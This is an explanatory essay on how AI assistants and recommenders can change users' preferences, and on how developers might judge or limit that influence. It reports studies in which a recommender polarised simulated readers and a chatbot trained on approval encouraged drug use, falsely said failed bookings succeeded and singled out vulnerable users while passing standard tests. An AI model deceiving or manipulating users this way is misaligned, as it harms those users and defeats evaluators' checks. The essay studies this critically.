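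Adding the same selection step to a simulated news recommender made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The goal had not changed, so a developer could introduce this kind of influence through what looked like a routine technical improvement. Krueger and colleagues tried moving programs between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

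*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender that chose 30 political articles in a row for each reader. A strongly left-wing reader started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. The simulation assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made readers more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The recommender learned to spend the first quarter of the sequence finding out which side a reader was on. During the second quarter it showed left-wing readers mostly right-wing articles, which reduced clicks at the time but made those readers more likely to click left-wing articles later. It exploited every type of reader except the centrist.

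The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence of how real readers respond. It does show that a standard learning method will find and use such an effect if there is one. Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain that existing safeguards against tampering with a reward function mostly don't help, because the recommender changes the reader without changing its reward function, and a click is worth as much as before.

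### Training on people's approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in chatbots. They repeatedly retrained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other models. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

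When a booking failed, the chatbot sometimes discouraged the user from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is the closest parallel to the donor, since a traveller who no longer wants to go has no reason to mind that the booking failed. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often discouraged users from travelling.

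This can happen even when few users are vulnerable. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model.

Developers have long since surpassed these small models, and simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also trained models on simulated audiences, points out that real people can use outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

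In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, among other changes that together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so the company went ahead. It started withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

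OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, which gets the next click but loses readers' trust. But a longer time horizon can also increase the gain from influencing people, as it did with the yearly donor, where changing her preferences produced a net gain only from the fourth year.

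More recent evidence suggests that ordinary training doesn't always create a strong incentive to take over users' decisions. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such models predict which replies people would prefer and supply the reward during training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that invited bad replies, such as a flat verdict on a question of values that the user should settle. They kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the replies that the preference model rated highest didn't make such verdicts much more or less common, so the model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged taking over people's judgments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), published a month later, works out the conditions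 under which people's comparisons tilt the reward towards agreement and training then makes a model more sycophantic.

### What remains when the incentive is gone

Suppose a developer scores the assistant on the donor's original values. A and C now both score 6, and B scores 4. This removes the incentive to influence her under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because A leaves her alone and scores as high as any other policy. But C scores just as high, so the scoring doesn't stop the assistant from following it. The assistant might change her values from 6 and 4 to 9 and 3 just by describing local charities in warmer detail, a habit it could have learned from its training text.

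Krueger and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent the change. They would not want to prevent every such change, since people should be free to respond to good arguments and evidence.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that some influence is unavoidable because people partly form their preferences by interacting with others and with technology. They cite evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes the chance of survival rather than the equivalent chance of death. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Asking the donor which charity she prefers could therefore strengthen a very weak preference.

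Small changes may also build on each other. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats the user and the model as one system, in which a slightly different question can produce a noticeably different answer, which then affects the next question. If the assistant's first reply mentions the food bank's volunteers, the donor may ask about volunteering, and ten minutes later they may have discussed only the local charity. This can happen even if the assistant is not rewarded for persuading her.

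If the assistant changes the donor's preferences, whether by design or by accident, her later approval is weaker evidence that it served her well. Suppose an assistant serves half its users well and half badly. If 90% of the well-served users approve of it and 30% of the badly served users do, an approving user has a 75% chance of having been served well. Now suppose the assistant also makes users more likely to approve of whatever it did, so the approval rates rise to 95% and 90%. The chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% we would assume without knowing whether the user approved.

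The donor who ends up at 3 and 9 may have learned something true about the global charity and be right to approve. But she would also have approved under policy C, so we need another way to find out whether the assistant served her well.

There is good evidence that an assistant can change people's judgments and gain their approval at the same time. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain they were in the right, and that people also rated it higher and trusted it more, including on moral matters.

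Among conversations rated by real Claude users, those in which users seemed to take on false beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users acted against their values got a much lower share. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret, which users often expressed in the second kind of conversation but seldom in the first. Feedback can therefore reveal changes that people notice and dislike, but not changes they are unaware of or have come to welcome.

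This matters more the more an assistant changes people's views. If it changes them as little as the chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment did, their approval keeps most of its value as evidence. Developers can measure the change by randomly giving some donors an assistant and others none, then comparing the two groups' values. This comparison would not show whether the change was an improvement.

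### An assistant that interprets its own instructions

Every assistant needs some freedom to decide what a person's words or deeper aims require. An assistant that tries to be safer by doing exactly what people say, and ignoring what they would like to want, still needs this freedom. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both requests, so it has to decide which one better reflects what she wants.

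Suppose the donor writes, "Please send £500 to the food bank. I want to help people in need." The assistant could just send the money. If it had more latitude, it might decide that her deeper aim is to help people in need, argue that the global charity would help more of them, and ask whether she agrees. She thinks it over and says that is what she really meant. If anyone later asks why the money went abroad, the assistant can cite her agreement.

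But the assistant helped produce the donor's agreement. Another assistant could have argued that her deeper aim was loyalty to her town, and she could have said that this was what she really meant. If she would have agreed with either reading, her agreement can't show which was right. The two assistants are like policies B and C, except that they are judged by the donor's word instead of the score.

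A person whose preferences an assistant has changed may still report them sincerely. In Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiments, the advice people received affected even the judgments they said they would have made without it. Targeting people's deeper values doesn't avoid the problem, since Lyu and colleagues' randomly assigned chatbots shifted the principles people applied.

A donor's refusal is better evidence of what she cares about than her agreement. If she hears a persuasive case for the global charity and still chooses the food bank, she probably cares about the food bank in particular. But people may not refuse often. Sharma and colleagues found that in the Claude conversations where users were most inclined to hand over moral judgments, nearly all users actively asked for a verdict and few pushed back against it.

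Training can also distort how an assistant interprets people. When Williams and colleagues had their retrained models write out their reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misdescribing the user's situation. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, but if training rewards approval, an assistant with wide latitude can learn to find whichever "deeper aim" the user will most readily endorse.

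### Human advisers do this too

Nobody's preferences developed without influence. A fundraiser persuades a donor and later points to the donor's enthusiasm. A therapist helps a patient want different things, then asks whether the sessions are helping. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns set out to shape preferences, for example by discouraging smoking, and that many people consider this part of their job. If influence made approval worthless, we would have to dismiss nearly all advice, including the best we have received.

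The strongest objection to singling out AI is that human advisers raise the same problem, and this is partly right. A patient's gratitude is weak evidence of a therapist's quality too, which is one reason therapists also have qualifications, supervisors and complaints procedures. The comparison shows that people can manage the problem with other checks, but not that approval is enough on its own. Assistants may need stronger checks because of their scale, their uniformity, or their makers' control over the evidence.

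Scale doesn't change what one donor's approval can show, but it does affect what a system can learn in training. A fundraiser with 200 donors may never notice that a certain phrase works on a few lonely ones. Training on millions of ratings could detect this, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to identify 2% of its users. An advantage of scale is that a developer can test and correct one system for everyone. OpenAI fully withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update in about 24 hours, and nobody could retrain every fundraiser in the country that quickly.

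Uniform advice is harder for people to check by talking to each other. If 1,000 donors consult 1,000 fundraisers, some will favour global charities and others local ones, and donors who compare notes will hear both sides. If they all consult an assistant that follows policy B, a donor who asks her friends will hear the argument she has just accepted. Her friends' agreement will look like independent confirmation, although it came from the same assistant.

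Personalisation would not necessarily solve this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become its users' preferences over a long period of use. An assistant could tailor its case to each person, whereas traditional advertising has to appeal broadly. A thousand donors could each hear a different argument and all end up supporting the same charity. So far, though, personal details have added little to chatbots' persuasiveness.

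Developers' control is the best reason to treat assistants differently, because it affects what users' approval can show. The company that makes an assistant decides how it talks to people, which ratings to collect, how to use them in training and whether they are good enough for a release. The company can unintentionally train the assistant to elicit the high ratings that it then takes as proof of success. A fundraiser on commission also has a conflict of interest, but rarely designs the survey, keeps all the records and decides what counts as success.

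Even this difference is one of degree, and developers' control has limits. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days, partly because users could see that the model was flattering them and said so. But if an assistant gradually persuaded a donor to switch to another charity, and the donor was glad of the change, the donor would see no problem to report.

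## Which preferences the assistant should answer to

If a donor's present satisfaction is a poor standard for judging an assistant that can change her mind, another version of her preferences might work better. Her reference preferences are the version we choose to judge the assistant by, defined by when or under what conditions she holds them. The main candidates are what she wanted before the conversation, what she would have wanted without the assistant, what she endorses afterwards, and what she endorses both before and after.

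The table shows how the three policies from the donor example score under each candidate. The donor starts by valuing the local charity at 6 and the global one at 4. For the second row, suppose she would have read a newspaper article about the global charity without the assistant, and ended up valuing the local one at 5 and the global one at 7. The last row uses the lower of the "before" and "after" scores because a policy has to satisfy her at both times.

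| Reference preferences | A: leaves her values alone, funds local | B: talks her into funding global | C: makes her fonder of local, funds local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Without the assistant | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| After the conversation | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Both before and after | 6 | 4 | 6 |

None of the candidates ranks A above C, which funds the same charity, so none of them discourages needless persuasion.

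### Before, without, after or both

The conversation can't have affected what the donor wanted before it, and a developer can verify those preferences by having her write them down first. Those preferences rule out B. But someone who has used an assistant for a year no longer has a baseline free of its influence. Resetting the baseline doesn't solve this, because if the developer recorded the user's values every eight weeks, a drift as small as the one in Kalla's field experiment would probably go undetected each time.

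An assistant that serves a person's earlier preferences can also hold that person back. Carroll and colleagues, whose formal model the donor example follows, describe a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences that a patient, Charlie, has at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot has an incentive to encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he stopped wanting it.

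The second candidate, what she would have wanted without the assistant, allows for changes that would have happened anyway. A randomised comparison can estimate these only on average, and nobody can observe what one donor would have come to want. It is also unclear whether the comparison should replace the assistant with nothing, a search engine or a friend who volunteers at the local charity. Under this standard, the assistant also gets no credit for teaching her something she would otherwise never have learned.

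Her later endorsement is the easiest to collect, and it reflects whatever she has learned. But B and C score equally on it, though they leave her with opposite views. Waiting before asking her helps only with changes that fade. Many political changes faded within a month, but the drop in conspiracy beliefs was still there after two months. Kanwal and Tran use later endorsement as one condition among several. An assistant fails it if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative. They leave open how to find out what the person would have preferred, and the answer may depend on when the person is asked.

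Requiring approval both before and after is stricter, and a developer can check it by asking twice. Carroll and colleagues go further, calling a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Whether a policy passes can depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. B fails if the donor would have given the £500 to the local charity herself, because B scores 2 points lower under her original values. B passes if the money would have stayed in her bank account, because she always values a gift to either charity at more than zero. Doing nothing is the only policy that passes for Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and for the man with the same numbers who could come to love running.

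The donor may also have preferences about the influence itself. Asking her beforehand whether she wants the assistant to argue with her can distinguish A from C, which her views about the charities cannot. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly. Asking is easy, but her consent covers only the influence she can foresee, and she may not expect a warm description of the volunteers to change how she feels.

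### Limiting the influence itself

A developer could instead forbid the assistant from changing how people's preferences would have developed without it. If the donor's values would have stayed at 6 and 4, only A follows this rule. Carroll and colleagues include this rule among the eight targets they compare, but in most of their examples it leaves the assistant with nothing to do. For example, a tutor that followed it could never get a pupil interested in chemistry.

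Penalties are a softer version of the same idea. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what a recommender had shown people and what they had chosen. The model infers people's preferences from their choices and predicts how a different recommender would change those preferences. The researchers then scored each recommendation against three sets of preferences: those people had at that moment, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which stand in for "natural" development. A recommender that gets people to like things they would not otherwise have liked does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

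All the users were simulated, so the researchers could check the results against the users' true preferences. The table compares a recommender trained only for long-term engagement with one trained on all three scores.

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" | −1.09 | 4.57 |

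The second recommender stayed much closer to what people had originally wanted, but engagement fell by about 30%, which is more than the slight loss the researchers describe. These results came from training directly on the simulated users, whereas a real developer would have to rely on the learned model. With that model, the researchers still ranked the two recommenders correctly. Its estimate for the second was nearly right, but it put the total for the engagement-only recommender, the one a developer would most need to catch, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

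The donor example shows another weakness. The researchers gave the three scores equal weight. If the donor's values would otherwise have stayed the same, C gets 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 points, A gets 18 and B gets 17. B drops from joint first to last, but C still wins. A would come first only if the penalty were larger than the gain from changing her. The random recommender also has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, because a chatbot that answered at random would influence people too.

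Kanwal and Tran propose a cap on how far people's average preferences under the assistant may differ from those under some baseline, such as a human tutor in education. It would limit both the total difference and the difference at any one step. If we add up the changes in the donor's two values, B moves her by 8 points and C by 4, so a cap of 5 would forbid B and allow C. A cap also treats good and bad changes alike. If the local charity had closed, learning this should take its value from 6 to 0. Because the comparison uses averages, an assistant could also make half of a group of similar donors much fonder of the local charity and the other half much less fond without appearing to influence anyone.

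Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the assistant's incentive to change people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want there and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The developer draws a causal diagram and finds every route by which an action could earn reward. Training then ignores the routes that run through the delicate part by calculating what each action would have earned if that part had followed its default course.

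They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. The agent could push the person into a river and get 10 points, or take the long way round and get 1. Under the new objective, it scores the short path as if the person were still there, which makes that path worthless, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. So the agent can respond to changes in the delicate part but gains nothing by causing them.

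If a developer treated the donor's values as delicate and took no change as the default, the scores would again be 6, 4 and 6, which don't discourage C. Farquhar and colleagues recognise this limit. Their method is safe only if unintended influence is harmless, a property they call stability. When they tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, readers' interests still drifted, but more slowly. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw.

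Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear arguments from all sides. Kalla's eight-week result fits this, but moral judgments that people are unsure of may be less stable.

Both methods depend on a good model of how people change, and no such model exists for an assistant that people consult about everything from tax to bereavement. Path-specific objectives also need a correct causal diagram. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish the effects in the diagram, so the developer has to simulate them or make further assumptions.

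### Judging how the change came about

Perhaps we should worry more about how an assistant changed someone than about how much. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges a change's legitimacy by how it happened, and largely by whether the person steered it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

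Suppose the donor suspects that she cares too little about people far away. She asks the assistant for the best case for the global charity, reads it and is gradually persuaded. Suppose instead that she had never asked, and the assistant mentioned the global charity whenever she paid a bill. She could end up at 3 and 9 either way, but she was in charge of the change only in the first case.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, make a related distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, because good arguments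 can still have bad results. For example, an assistant might rationally persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child who turns out to be allergic to it.

Judging the process lets a reviewer check a transcript for manipulation without first deciding which charity is better. But El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body. They add that a long series of conversations can influence people in steps too small to notice, so each transcript might look harmless by itself.

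Accuracy is the easiest part of the process to check and a reasonable minimum, but accurate advice can still mislead people through carefully selected truths. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the ways a system can distort a choice. Checking facts helps even less with moral advice, which may contain no false statements.

The effect of disclosure is harder to interpret. The debunking chatbots and the biased writing assistants both still influenced people after disclosure, which may mean that their influence was well founded or that it was hard to resist. A large drop in influence is more informative. When a short notice halves a chatbot's effect on political attitudes, some of that effect probably depended on people not being on their guard. But a warning can make people suspicious of good arguments as well as bad ones.

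A transcript that shows the assistant inviting objections doesn't show whether the person was able to object. People who don't notice an influence have no reason to object to it, and those who know they are talking to an AI may not bother to argue back. Giving people room to object might mean letting them sleep on a decision and sending shorter, slower replies. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its lead over trained debaters when its replies were shorter and slower.

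Exposure to opposing advice is the most promising of these tests because it shows whether the new view survives counterarguments. A developer could give donors two assistants, one for each charity, and randomise which speaks last. If donors mostly side with the last speaker, the conversation has not produced a settled preference. Reaching the same choice in either order would be better evidence of one. Wolff's study of disagreeing advisers suggests that opposition can at least reduce the influence of a single recommendation. But the opposing adviser has to be accurate too, because a debate between an honest assistant and a dishonest one could leave someone worse informed than a conversation with the honest one alone.

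Policy B could pass all of these tests. The assistant might give the donor accurate figures on lives saved, disclose that it was making a case, point out what the local charity would lose and suggest she hear from someone who worked there. If she still ended up at 3 and 9, there would be little to object to, even though she would reject the result under her original preferences. Policy C would look worse if the assistant had kept praising the local charity to someone who had already decided to support it. Process tests can therefore distinguish between cases that have equal scores.

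### When the earlier preferences are the problem

An assistant that protected every existing preference would get in the way of people's learning. Kanwal and Tran report earlier research in which mistaken folk theories shaped students' preferences about their education, and correcting the mistakes changed what the students wanted. They propose that an assistant must never add to the factual errors behind a person's preferences, and may reduce those errors where the evidence is reliable. This rule covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement.

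Deprivation can distort preferences without any false belief. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which people form when they come to want only what they can get. He doubted that satisfying such preferences should count as a success, because the lack of options had produced them. He distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately learning to be content with less.

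Suppose a woman works for a firm that has never promoted women. She asks an assistant to help her request a small pay rise and mentions that she doesn't want to be a manager. If the assistant only helps her ask for a little more money, it satisfies all four reference preferences, including what she wanted before the conversation, what she would have wanted without it, and what she endorses afterwards. Yet checking the advice against these preferences would not show that the firm's history may have shaped her ambitions. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is useful for limiting manipulation, but say it isn't enough where existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction.

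However, if an assistant may override any preference it considers adaptive, it can dismiss almost anything a person says. She may just like her job. It is safer for the assistant to inform her about her options and let her decide. It could tell her what managers earn and which nearby firms promote women, and then write the letter she asked for. If she learns that she could have the post and still doesn't want it, there is much less reason to call her preference adaptive.

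A fairer approach to change might count a person's past and future preferences as well as their present ones. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues for this using the decision to adopt a child. Someone who doesn't much want children may know that becoming a parent would make them want to be one. Pettigrew suggests treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because of the sacrifices they made. He leaves open how much weight each should get.

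This is a plausible way for people to make their own decisions, but it works badly as a target for an assistant that can influence who they become. Suppose we give the donor's later self a weight of w and her original self a weight of 1 − w. A scores 6, because her values never change. C scores 6 + 3w, which beats A whenever w is above 0. B scores 4 + 5w, which beats A when w is above 0.4. Because the later self's ratings count, the assistant can score higher by changing the donor into someone who is easier to please.

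### Changing how readily people reconsider

Some proposals rely on what a person would endorse after reflection. Relying on reflection helps only if the assistant hasn't also changed how the person reflects. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested whether a conversation could change intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. Psychologists have usually considered intellectual humility a stable trait, and a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy summer camp had both failed to raise it.

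The researchers randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the 12-minute humility conversation, the chatbot had people explain humility in their own words, apply it to given situations, and then come up with their own examples. It asked one open question at a time, building on the person's last answer. The comparison group talked for about as long about health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

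Participants rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.19 points (a standardised effect of 0.46). Right after the conversation, 14.5% of the humility group had improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the comparison group. Two weeks later, when 346 people answered again, the difference in average gains was still 0.19 points.

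The survey questions closely followed the lesson. The chatbot was instructed to teach people to recognise the limits of their knowledge, be open to opposing views and be willing to revise their beliefs on strong evidence. The survey then asked whether they accept that their beliefs may be wrong, value opinions different from their own and reconsider their beliefs when they see new evidence. Some participants may just have learned which answers an intellectually humble person would give, and still remembered them two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten argue that behavioural tests of humility are hard to design, because someone who yields in an argument might only be avoiding a quarrel. But without such a test, the experiment shows a lasting change in how people describe themselves, not necessarily in how they handle disagreement.

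If the change was real, it complicates any standard based on reflection. An assistant could make the donor readier to doubt her own views, present its case for the global charity, and then ask what she thought on reflection. Every step might be honest, and many people would be pleased to become more humble. The first step might even protect her against bad arguments, since Mahjabin and Baten cite research linking humility to better judgment and less belief in conspiracy theories. But the experiment didn't test whether the humility conversation made people easier or harder to persuade. Until someone tests this, we can't assume that a person's reflective judgment is independent of the assistant that helped them reflect.

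### What developers' rules say

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects a premise that all the reference preferences share, which is that alignment should be based on preferences. It proposes that AI systems instead meet standards suited to their social role. We judge an accountant partly by the rules of accountancy, whatever the client wants. For an assistant that handles donations, a standard might be to pay the charity the donor names and raise an alternative no more than once, unless the donor asks for more. C could break that rule even though every reference preference in the table tolerates it. Someone still has to write the standards, and the companies that make assistants currently write most of them.

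Anthropic published the current version of *Claude's constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document instructs Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Anthropic mostly relies on good values and judgment rather than strict rules, and accepts that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It reserves firm rules for cases such as those where mistakes would be very costly or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

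OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An early version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Taken literally, that would discourage a model from talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. A later version replaced it with "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions, which includes not steering them with an agenda.

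Some of these protections are only defaults. Mowshowitz's list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* puts the rule about assuming an objective point of view among those that users can override, which makes sense for a student who wants to practice arguing against a one-sided opponent. The list also includes a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Even the more explicit rules leave the model some room for interpretation, because it has to judge where debate practice ends and manipulation begins.

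Outsiders could check whether a model follows several parts of these rules. Researchers can fact-check its answers, ask it the same question while posing as a supporter and then as an opponent of a policy, and see whether it follows a developer's instructions to manipulate voters. They can also randomly assign people to use the model and measure whether their views change, as Aldahoul and colleagues did with models answering in their usual way. This kind of test can reveal a consistent slant even if nobody at the company intended one.

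It is much harder to check whether a model used good judgment in a particular conversation or steered someone to serve an agenda. Outsiders don't normally see the conversations, and they can't tell what a donor wanted before she first talked to the model. They also can't see which replies the company rewarded in training, so the assistant could become more persuasive while the published rules stayed the same.
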